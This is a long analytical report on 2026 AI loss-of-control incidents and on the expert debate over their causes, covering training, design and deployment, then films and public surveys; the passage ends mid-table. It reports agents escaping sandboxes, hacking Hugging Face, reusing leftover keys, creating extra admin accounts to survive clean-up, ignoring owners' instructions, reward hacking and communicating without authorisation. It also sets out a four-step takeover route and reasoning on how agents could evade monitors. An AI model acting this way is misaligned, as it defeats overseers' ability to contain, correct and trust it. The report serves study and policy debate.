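Some incidents happened while a model was in use, rather than in a test or a training run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing safety tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

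Similar reports about finished products appeared later in the year. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, which relies partly on Reuters reporting, says that Meta's assistant Muse read an employee's private Signal messages, though the employee didn't recall giving it access. Meta called the cases isolated and blamed several on hallucination, in which a model produces false information. The article also says that Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit.

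The same article describes two of xAI's Grok Bot agents, which tried 31 times in five days to reach apps connected to employees' accounts at NewCore, an AI agent security company. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. Those instructions failed, but access controls kept every attempt from reaching any data. NewCore sells protection against such attempts, so it has a reason to publicise the case.

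The table compares the main cases. Several entries rest on company statements or on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Task | Contributing causes | How it was noticed | Harm done | Was control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hacking test | Habits from training, impossible tasks, software flaws, reduced safeguards, weak monitoring | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Theft of credentials and private code, access to five customer datasets | Yes, after Hugging Face cut off access and OpenAI stopped the tests |
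| OpenAI's own systems, July | Hacking test | As above, plus keys that earlier agents had left behind | Security alert on 19 July | Administrator access, 956 secrets read | Yes, though OpenAI had to rebuild some systems |
| Anthropic, four cases | Security tests | Mistaken internet connection, models' failure to stop at real targets | Unclear | Personal data read, records deleted, malicious package installed | One model backed off; otherwise unclear |
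| UK AI Security Institute, August | Security tests | Tendency to manipulate people | The institute's own findings | 19 recorded actions, effects unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training run | Weak sandbox, no automatic stop | Automatic alert within minutes | Contact with an outside chatbot | Yes, after two more hours |
| OpenAI, 17 October | Writing a health and fitness document | Compaction, possibly training against prompt injection | Automatic monitoring | None | The scripts never ran |
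| Meta's Muse, reported in November | Personal assistant | Wide access to a user's device, possibly hallucination | Meta employees | Private messages read | Signal blocked screenshots, but calls this remedy incomplete |
| xAI's Grok Bot, reported in November | Workplace assistant | Failure to follow instructions, saved connections to apps | NewCore | None found | Access controls held |

### Loss of control, or weak containment?

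Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening". In his main example, OpenAI lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to agents that had escaped, broken into Hugging Face and then come back. He added that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

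OpenAI's report supports much of Russell's summary, but the events were less connected than the summary implies. According to the report, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems were separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server with keys that earlier agents had left behind. No single group of agents escaped and returned. That may not be reassuring, since one set of agents made a takeover easier for agents from another test.

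The Indian Express describes an essay on the incidents by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join Berkeley. They say that companies had weaker basic controls than they had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. But they don't conclude that people are losing control of AI, because the agents were still trying to complete assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there was little evidence that agents had lasting goals of their own.

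One reading concerns containment, which limits what a system can reach, and the other concerns control, which means that people can direct, correct and stop it. A system can be contained even if it ignores every instruction. OpenAI's containment had gaps, but they don't explain why so many agents used them after writing that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also treats the incident as more than a security failure, saying that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

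The Indian Express lists three kinds of evidence that would support a stronger claim of loss of control, and the cases of 2026 match them unevenly:

- *Agents pursuing their own goals.* The Hugging Face agents mostly wanted a better score on a test that people had set. Their willingness to fail their own tasks for the group fits this less well, though training in teamwork may explain it. The email scripts had nothing to do with the assigned document, but one confused agent is weak evidence of a lasting goal.
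- *Agents resisting attempts to stop them.* Agents created extra administrator accounts, which could have helped them survive a clean-up. When Hugging Face cut them off, however, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote mostly wrote that they would wait, or told the message board that their credentials no longer worked.
- *Agents repeatedly breaking through controls.* This did happen. Agents reached the internet less than two days after OpenAI had brought its rebuilt server online, and another agent escaped in September after further improvements.

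Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI's early repairs weren't a serious attempt at containment, because agents could still reach a shared server with undiscovered flaws. That is fair for July but less convincing for September, when OpenAI had already promised several layers of protection, although it was still putting some in place.

People could intervene once they knew what was happening. On 19 July responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. Before that, they could have stopped the agents but didn't know they needed to. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. On that view, someone who can shut a system down but has no useful information about it has only partial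 control.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The European Commission's wording would cover the July events, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents. The narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report* wouldn't cover them, because people regained control without extreme cost. Under the definition used in this report, these incidents were control failures, and the July one was serious.

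*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out a scale of warning levels. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in production (systems in real use), several warning signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, but it used deception and unauthorised resources and harmed another company's production systems. The scale does not seem to allow for a test that affects systems outside the laboratory, so an analyst could defend either level, depending on whether "production" refers to the agent or its victim.

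For now, the containment reading is more useful in practice for most of these cases, because better isolation and a faster response would have prevented or shortened almost all of them. Russell's reading is more useful as a warning against relying on barriers alone, since the agents found flaws that OpenAI's security staff hadn't known about, and later models may find more.

### Which incidents become public

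Almost all the detailed evidence comes from tests and training, and from a few companies that published it by choice or under pressure, which affects what anyone can conclude about causes. In July, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible, so the behaviour was probably far more common there than in ordinary use. But tests leave transcripts that experts can study. When an assistant on someone's phone does something odd, the owner may never notice or report it.

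Companies also know of more cases than they have published. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 incidents public, about a third at most. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. In September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). The complaint adds Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among others.

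At least one incident came to light only because outsiders went looking. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and the same activity on a busy website might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

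Attention can also make incidents seem more frequent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate so far. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, near the start of that period, and people may have been more willing to report strange behaviour afterwards. Agents were probably also becoming more capable and more widely used, and the count alone is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

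OpenAI set limits even on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues covered only events up to 13 July, so they didn't study the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Their agreed questions also left out how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some editorial decisions reflected a worry that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

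According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced the behaviour. OpenAI has since announced a trial that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may still withhold material. OpenAI objects that California's suit singles out one company for a problem all large developers share. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it while most developers publish much less about their own incidents.

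## Which cause do experts think matters most, and why do they disagree?

Experts drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face attack. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, describe two main reactions. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, and they expect worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly blamed companies for skipping basic precautions. A few well-known computer scientists object instead that companies are building the wrong kind of machine.

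Hardly any of these experts think one cause is enough by itself to lead to loss of control. They disagree about which cause most needs work, and much of that disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do.

### Goals that nobody chose

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, made one of the best-known arguments that loss of control originates in training. She imagined a company that trains a model on many kinds of work and rewards it whenever human reviewers rate the result highly. Reviewers sometimes mistakenly prefer a report that sounds right to one that is right. On those occasions, a model that chases ratings earns more reward than an honest one, so training favours it. As long as people check the work closely, both models behave well, so tests can't tell them apart. The difference appears only after the company has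 handed over so much work that a bad rating no longer matters.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that a model which understands how people train and monitor it can cheat when no one will notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who found energy-rich food, but whose descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that a superintelligent system trained by present methods would likewise end up wanting things that nobody chose, and probably wouldn't want to keep people alive.

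Recent training methods may have made the problem worse. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* traces this year's incidents to "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a form of the training described earlier, in which a scoring program can reward cheating as readily as honest work. This explains why so many agents had the same habits, but it does not fully explain the incidents, because a secure sandbox would have prevented those agents from harming anyone outside it.

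Sceptics reply that these habits fall far short of a system having its own goals. A reader of Cotra's post on the incident suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that messaging and concealment happened to help. According to The Indian Express, the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues that words such as "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes the same complaint about a popular account that compared a coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon. One agent wrote of a gut feeling that it should "sacrifice" itself, but Olson sees no evidence that it felt anything or understood what death is.

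In *AI #178*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the models "just want to complete tasks" but thinks this is bad enough, because they use methods they know the user wouldn't want, sometimes including ones the user has tried to block. If that tendency grows along with ability, he expects supervision to fail eventually, and he would restart training from the beginning if necessary.

This is a good answer to the sceptics, but it supports less than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. An agent that cares only about its present task has little reason to take over the world permanently. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in late 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model found agents trying to mine cryptocurrency. Money is useful for almost any goal, so this may hint at broader aims, but the evidence is weak because the attempts don't show what the agents would have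 done with the money.

The July attack changed Cotra's own estimate. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says she had assumed that a few agents broke out separately and wanted the answer keys. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Readers asked how that could possibly happen, and two days later she expanded the post with a route:

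1. Agents set up a lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, where they keep running without the company's knowledge. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of this within six months.
2. They weaken the company's security and monitoring, and draw newer and more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands over more and more work, until the group controls how it develops later systems.
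4. Governments and armies come to depend on those systems, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

The 50% is a judgment rather than a measurement, because nobody knows how long this route is or which part is hardest. Her six-month prediction covers only the first step, not a takeover. The last two steps require companies and governments to hand over a great deal, so even an account that starts from training depends on decisions about deployment.

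Soares did not change his mind after the attack. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, he calls it "GPT's first felony" and possibly a big moment for the world. He thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people could solve with enough time, so he wants a global agreement to slow down.

### A different kind of machine

Stuart Russell thinks the mistake comes earlier, in the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it optimise. Chin and colleagues summarise his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as arguing that the central difficulty is making machines' objectives match human ones, not intelligence itself. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's choices.

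A small calculation, based on work by Russell and his colleagues, shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10 points. If it acts at once, the average result is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points

If the machine waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it's good. The machine then averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so it does better by leaving her in charge of the off switch.

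The benefit of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the owner is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* points, which beats acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the machine has studied her until it's 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it will overrule any owner who is wrong more than 1% of the time. If what it has learned about her is wrong, it will confidently overrule her when it shouldn't.

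Russell argues that a machine should never become certain of what people want, because their preferences change and conflict. That seems right in theory, but it's much less clear how to build this uncertainty into a large language model, because developers don't directly write its beliefs about people or its other habits.

The incidents of 2026 fit Russell's diagnosis well. He says of the July attack that OpenAI asked its agents to do well in an exam and they did what would help. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) give a more everyday example in *AIs as Modern Genies*, where an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The request specified a place in the class but left out everything else the customer would have cared about.

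Some design changes would be much smaller than Russell's. OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment in the attack: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* suggests that persistence is more or less built in when a system rewards success more clearly than stopping. A developer could give full marks to an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible, but would then have to catch agents that gave up on possible ones.

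Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, would rather not build agents where they could become dangerous. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without acting on them. It would develop possible explanations of the data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could also guard other systems by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Ordinary software would block the action if that chance was too high.

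A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which command would be most likely to empty a bank account, run that command, report the result and ask again. Harnesses already run today's models in much the same loop. Companies also have a strong reason to build agents, because customers pay for finished work. Bengio's proposal to use the system as a guard partly addresses this problem, since a guard is useful even when agents are widespread. But whether a non-agentic system stays non-agentic depends on whoever deploys it, not on its weights.

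Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is less worried about current systems because he thinks they're a dead end. One of his arguments is that small errors accumulate. If a language model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, the chance that it's still on course after 500 tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But the assumption that it never recovers is weak. Agents often notice that a command has failed and try another, and in July hundreds of them kept working towards shared aims for days.

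LeCun would replace language models with systems that plan using a model of the world, and would build guardrails into the objective so that the planner couldn't choose an action that broke them. This brings back Russell's problem, because a person has to write the guardrails and might well forget something, such as the other people in the gym class. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails over many versions, as they did with jet engines. That is reasonable if early failures are small enough to learn from, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they will be.

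### Control through how people use AI

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" without drastic policies. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being treated as a separate species. According to a critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expected controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs and considered "superintelligence" incoherent as usually conceived. In their view, a system's power comes partly from what people choose to connect it to.

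The incidents led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise this view. They now say they had expected companies to take better precautions and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, because its abilities grow so unevenly. But they still consider deployment the most important cause. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so an extra pound spent on AI control (safeguards outside the model) will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also object to treating every rogue agent as a step towards catastrophe, and would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

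They add that neither alignment nor control protects against people who set out to cause harm, so defences must also exist outside AI companies.

Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI needed stronger sandboxes and better supervision, but thinks that dwelling on these fixes lets the company avoid the real problem. He says the models aren't yet trying very hard to hide what they do, and that this will change. There is already some reason to worry about supervision that relies on AI. Platformer quotes the METR investigators as saying they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them when it helped analyse the transcripts. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed them.

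Narayanan and Kapoor say control can keep pace with better models if there is enough investment in research, in turning known techniques into usable tools, and in changing organisations so that people use them. They don't claim that control is already solved. This position is easier to defend than their 2025 one but less comforting, because it depends on companies doing what they have just failed to do.

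If the methods already existed, why didn't OpenAI use them? David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned and blamed the industry's culture. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. Robinson thinks the companies are careless about more ordinary dangers, and that specific rules won't be enough to change this. Olson likewise thinks the drama about agent civilisations distracts from people at OpenAI who had warning signs months earlier and didn't act.

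Stix and colleagues also start with access and permissions, but for the more modest reason that people can change these now. They expect the danger to grow within a couple of years, which makes a partial remedy worth having before anyone finds a complete one. A critic could object that they focus on what is easiest to change rather than what matters most, but they haven't told others to stop looking elsewhere.

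Uuk and colleagues argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developer's intentions stays controllable, and that an unaligned one might too if the safeguards are good enough. The case for putting deployment first rests entirely on the second claim. The first seems to conflict with the "pure malfunctions" that Stix and colleagues expect even from aligned systems. It holds only if "aligned" means that a system pursues its developer's aims whatever happens to it, which no engineer can promise of any machine.

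### Carlsmith's chain

A report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, first circulated in 2021, offers a way to see how these positions fit together. It breaks the argument that power-seeking AI is dangerous into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, in brief | His estimate | Argument that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
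| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | LeCun's doubts about present architectures |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Bengio's case for systems that don't act |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Cotra, Yudkowsky and Soares on training; Russell on objectives |
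| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage (over $1 trillion) | 65% | Limits on access and permissions |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Containment, and society's defences |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly a question of ethics |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%, though Carlsmith soon raised his overall figure to more than 10%. This particular disaster requires both misaligned systems and people who deploy them, so it would not happen if either were missing.

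If a reader who believes alignment is very hard raises Carlsmith's third estimate from 40% to 90% and leaves the rest alone, the total rises to about 12%. Even assigning 95% to every premise gives a total of only 74%. Someone who expects near-certain doom must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about much more than training.

Soares, who reviewed the report, gave a total above 75%. He has objected that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes any conclusion look unlikely, and that the world could go wrong in many other ways. He has a point about the other ways, since Carlsmith's figure doesn't cover, for example, deliberate misuse of AI or slow disempowerment by systems that don't seek power. The objection to multiplication is weaker because each estimate is supposed to assume that the earlier steps have happened, though people may be bad at doing that.

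The July attack shows that the word "deploy" is ambiguous. If deployment means selling a product, the chain leaves out an attack by agents that a company was still evaluating. Deployment has to include tests and internal use, which Narayanan and Kapoor found missing from their own essay too.

### Why did company leaders ask to slow down?

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development of the most powerful AI. The Indian Express notes that the three have usually disagreed about regulation, so their agreement made people suspicious. OpenAI said that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

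Some of the pressure came from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. NPR reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also says the race needs to slow down or stop, which would take coordination between companies and governments.

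Critics see commercial interests in these warnings. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist quoted by The Indian Express, says companies describe AI as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool that someone misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering" because both descriptions reduce the company's blame. She also says that if only the builders can understand a technology, they get to decide what counts as a risk. Talk of future catastrophe can draw attention away from rules that would bind them today. Olson objects to the word "labs", which makes commercial firms sound like neutral research centres.

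A slowdown that bound every company could also benefit the leading ones financially, because they would keep their lead and spend less on chips. If only one company were bound, it would lose customers.

Their behaviour since then gives the critics some support. Hindustan Times remarks that AI companies call for slowing down but never seem to follow through. On the day Anthropic went public, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Never" is a bit unfair, since OpenAI paused training for several days after an agent escaped in September, but most people wouldn't call that slowing down.

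None of this shows that the warnings are insincere. In the earlier example of two firms choosing how closely to supervise their agents, both preferred joint caution to joint haste, but neither would be cautious alone. An honest company in that position would call for a joint slowdown and keep racing until it got one. A cynical company would do the same, so statements alone can't distinguish them. Actions that a cynical company would be less willing to take could, such as accepting legal liability for its agents or letting inspectors stop a training run.

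Commercial interest less easily explains the views of staff who left. Mowshowitz reports that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. This is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

Several of these experts could favor a slower pace, for different reasons. Soares wants time to solve alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want standards for how companies govern themselves, which they see as a key way to set the pace. Russell has pointed to a declaration by the leaders of Finland and Norway that would legally bar systems from the market if they failed tests of safety and control. LeCun's view gives the least reason to wait, because slowing work he considers a dead end would achieve little.

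### What the disagreement turns on

Experts disagree partly over how capable future systems will be. If LeCun is right about language models, or if the concept of superintelligence is as incoherent as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025, people will mostly face systems like today's, and careful deployment might be enough. If systems outthink their overseers, the safeguards those overseers design look much weaker.

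People also disagree about whether containment can hold. Suppose monitoring catches 95% of an agent's harmful attempts. If nobody acts on the alarms, then out of 100 attempts at least one will almost certainly get through:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

But if people shut everything down at the first alarm, harm happens only if the first attempt succeeds, which has a 5% chance. OpenAI's staff received an alarm in June and let the tests continue, so the July attack is better evidence of how people respond than of how good monitoring can be. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Mowshowitz worries that monitors won't keep catching 95% of attempts, because a more capable agent may learn what the monitor looks for and wait until it can succeed on the first attempt.

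Whether the harm would be sudden or slow matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect continuity, with misbehaviour becoming obvious while it is still far from causing serious harm. They cite the incidents as support, since the agents were incompetent at covering their tracks and the public reaction was fierce. Cotra looks at the same tracks and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, she says, and could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people. The next group might give no such warning. Her reading is a little more convincing on this narrow point, because the agents' failure to hide from people is weak evidence about ability if they weren't trying. It still doesn't show that they would have succeeded. (Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment expect neither a sudden attack nor an obvious warning.)

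Some of the disagreement is only about what "origin" means. People who blame training usually mean something without which the attack wouldn't have happened, and they're right that better-trained agents would have left Hugging Face alone. That can be true even if deployment is also to blame in the sense its critics usually mean, as the point where the attack would have been easiest to prevent, since OpenAI could have switched off the tests. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, accordingly asks for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", Hindustan Times reports. Experts still disagree about whether such an easy way to prevent an attack will be available next time.

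Some people have already changed their minds because of evidence. In *It’s worse*, the economist Gans (2026) explains that he was an optimist who wanted to wait for signs of real harm before slowing AI down. After reading the outside investigation of the attack, he decided that those signs had arrived, though he doubts there are good ways to respond. Others would need different evidence, much of which could be collected.

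| Position | What should weaken it | What should strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | More capable models, trained on cleaner rewards, respect limits even when nothing enforces them and they see no sign of a test | Agents pursue an aim after their task has ended, or hide it from people |
| Design first: Russell and Bengio | Ordinary agents accept correction more reliably as they become more capable | An uncertain or non-agentic system does useful work at a similar cost |
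| Design first: LeCun | Language-model agents carry out plans over many weeks in unfamiliar settings | Progress stalls despite more chips and data |
| Deployment first | Agents defeat isolation and monitoring that outside experts have tested | Companies adopt known controls, and serious incidents fall while models improve |
| Access and permissions first, for practical reasons | Agents regularly talk people into removing limits, or get round them | Tight limits prevent harm at a cost that businesses will accept |

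Fewer reported incidents could mean that the safeguards work, that companies have stopped publishing incidents, or that agents have become better at hiding what they do. To tell these apart, outside testers would have to instruct a capable model to evade a company's monitoring and then count how often the company noticed.

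## How do films, news and public opinion picture the danger?

Film-makers imagined several ways of losing control of a computer long before any company had an AI agent to test. Audiences tend to remember HAL's red eye or the Terminator's metal skeleton, but the best-known films also give quite different explanations of what went wrong.

### Four films and their causes

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the antenna, the astronauts can't find one, and they discuss disconnecting HAL. It follows the conversation by reading their lips, then kills all but one of the crew. The film only hints at the reason, but the sequel, *2010*, explains that officials had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the mission from the astronauts, although its designers had built it to report information accurately. HAL couldn't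 do both while the astronauts were alive.

In *WarGames* (1983), a general decides after a missile test that he can't rely on his officers to launch when ordered. He wants to "get the men out of the loop", as the technology news site IT Brew recounts. The computer that replaces them constantly runs simulated wars. A teenage hacker dials into it, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game of nuclear war. The computer sets out to win, with no hostility toward anyone. When the hacker asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. Because it is connected to real missiles, it tries to win by finding the real launch codes, and it locks out the officers who try to interfere.

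In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the military had connected new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. One system, Skynet, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet had become self-aware and fired the missiles when its frightened operators tried to switch it off. The robots, including the killer on the first film's poster, came afterwards to hunt the survivors and played no part in the original loss of control.

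In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity, which began as a cyberweapon, takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another within days. It falsifies what people see online and relies on human followers for physical work. The film barely explains why the Entity wants most of humanity dead.

The table compares these stories with the two main kinds of expert account.

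| Account | What goes wrong | Where it begins | Speed | Malice needed? | Consciousness needed? | Robot body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | HAL kills the crew to avoid disconnection | Conflicting orders | Days | No | Left open | No |
| *WarGames* | A simulator tries to win with real missiles | A fixed objective, and a link to the weapons | Days | No | No | No |
| *The Terminator* | Skynet starts a nuclear war | People hand over control of the weapons | Moments | Hostility, or self-defence in the sequel | Yes, in the sequel | Only after the war |
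| *The Final Reckoning* | The Entity seizes nuclear arsenals | A cyberweapon escapes its makers | Days | Yes | Apparently | No |
| Experts on active loss of control | A system undermines control while pursuing some goal | Training, software and deployment together | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Experts on passive loss of control | People stop exercising meaningful oversight | Delegation and competition | Usually years | No | No | No |

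### Where fiction and experts agree

The computer in *WarGames* is a good example of goal misspecification. Its makers gave it the aim of winning and left out almost everything else they cared about, including the lives of people in the cities on its map. Stuart Russell makes much the same complaint about fixed objectives in general. The film's confusion between exercise and reality has also proved realistic, since one of Anthropic's models attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

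Crick (2026), in *Which games not to play*, uses the film *WarGames* to think about the limits of delegation. Seeing it as a boy showed him that a computer with a modem could reach other systems, institutions and people. The film's simulator was dangerous because it had this kind of access, and without a telephone line or a connection to the missiles it would have gone on playing its games harmlessly.

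*The Terminator* depicts a deployment choice that experts also consider dangerous. Before Skynet does anything, people have given it authority over nuclear weapons, which is one of the few uses that Stix and colleagues would refuse whatever the benefits. The digital rights group EFF finds that in stories of this kind, the computer either can launch the weapons itself or persuades people to launch them by simulating an attack. Leaving the launch decision to humans blocks only the first route, so a government also has to protect the information those humans rely on.

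In an interview with IT Brew, Garrett Gross, a security specialist who has watched *WarGames* more than 20 times, draws the lesson from it that people should write rules in advance and let machines enforce them. One such rule would forbid the war computer to change administrator passwords or look for launch codes. He doesn't want to rely on a person approving each action at the last moment, because an intruder already moving through a network could act before anyone responds. His approach is close to the principle of least privilege, and the evidence on how carelessly people approve Claude Code's requests supports his doubts about last-minute approval. It does depend on someone thinking of the right rules. Gross accepts that nobody can imagine every scenario, but thinks that trying would make systems safer.

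### Where they part company

Skynet's story turns on the moment it becomes self-aware. Expert accounts include no such moment, because a system that had learned to avoid shutdown would avoid it whether or not it felt anything. They also don't depend on hatred, and *WarGames*, though more than 40 years older than *The Final Reckoning*, is closer to them in this respect.

Speed is a more complicated difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), with the researchers who devised the warning levels described earlier, contrasts Hollywood's overnight takeover with a slow erosion of oversight. In their account, a model might first withhold information, later mislead people, and then act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. They think the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late.

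That interview appeared in February. The July break-in at Hugging Face spread within hours, as it might in a thriller, but the habits behind it had been developing for months. An event can build slowly and end quickly, so speed doesn't reliably distinguish a realistic account from a film.

Films also leave out most routine office decisions. A screenwriter could use the moment when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue, but gradual disempowerment would be much harder to film, since it might consist of thousands of sensible decisions to hand tasks to software. Films usually have a clear ending, too. In *WarGames*, the computer plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games can't be won, then immediately gives up nuclear war. Researchers who train real models have found no equally quick way to correct a fixed objective.

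### What do people fear?

Surveys suggest that the public's worries are broader than those shown in films. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK about four common hopes and four common fears for AI. One of the fears, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44% had heard of this idea, 45% were concerned by it and 7% were excited. About 30% thought it likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely.

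The fear that people would depend too much on machines, which might replace them in jobs and relationships, was better known (55%) and worried slightly more people (51%). The "Uprising" result is also hard to interpret because the question doesn't mention an attack. A respondent who agreed might have been imagining Skynet or only very capable office software.

Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI in their own words. Of the 622 who did, 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing something like thinking, and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers worry that picturing AI as a robot could draw attention to machines with guns and away from problems such as biased algorithms. The robot image could also lead people to mistakenly look for the source of loss of control in hardware.

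In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 1,100 people in Germany with those of 119 academic AI experts on 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. *AI & Society* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The scores below, from the preprint, run from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen) and are not probabilities.

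| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
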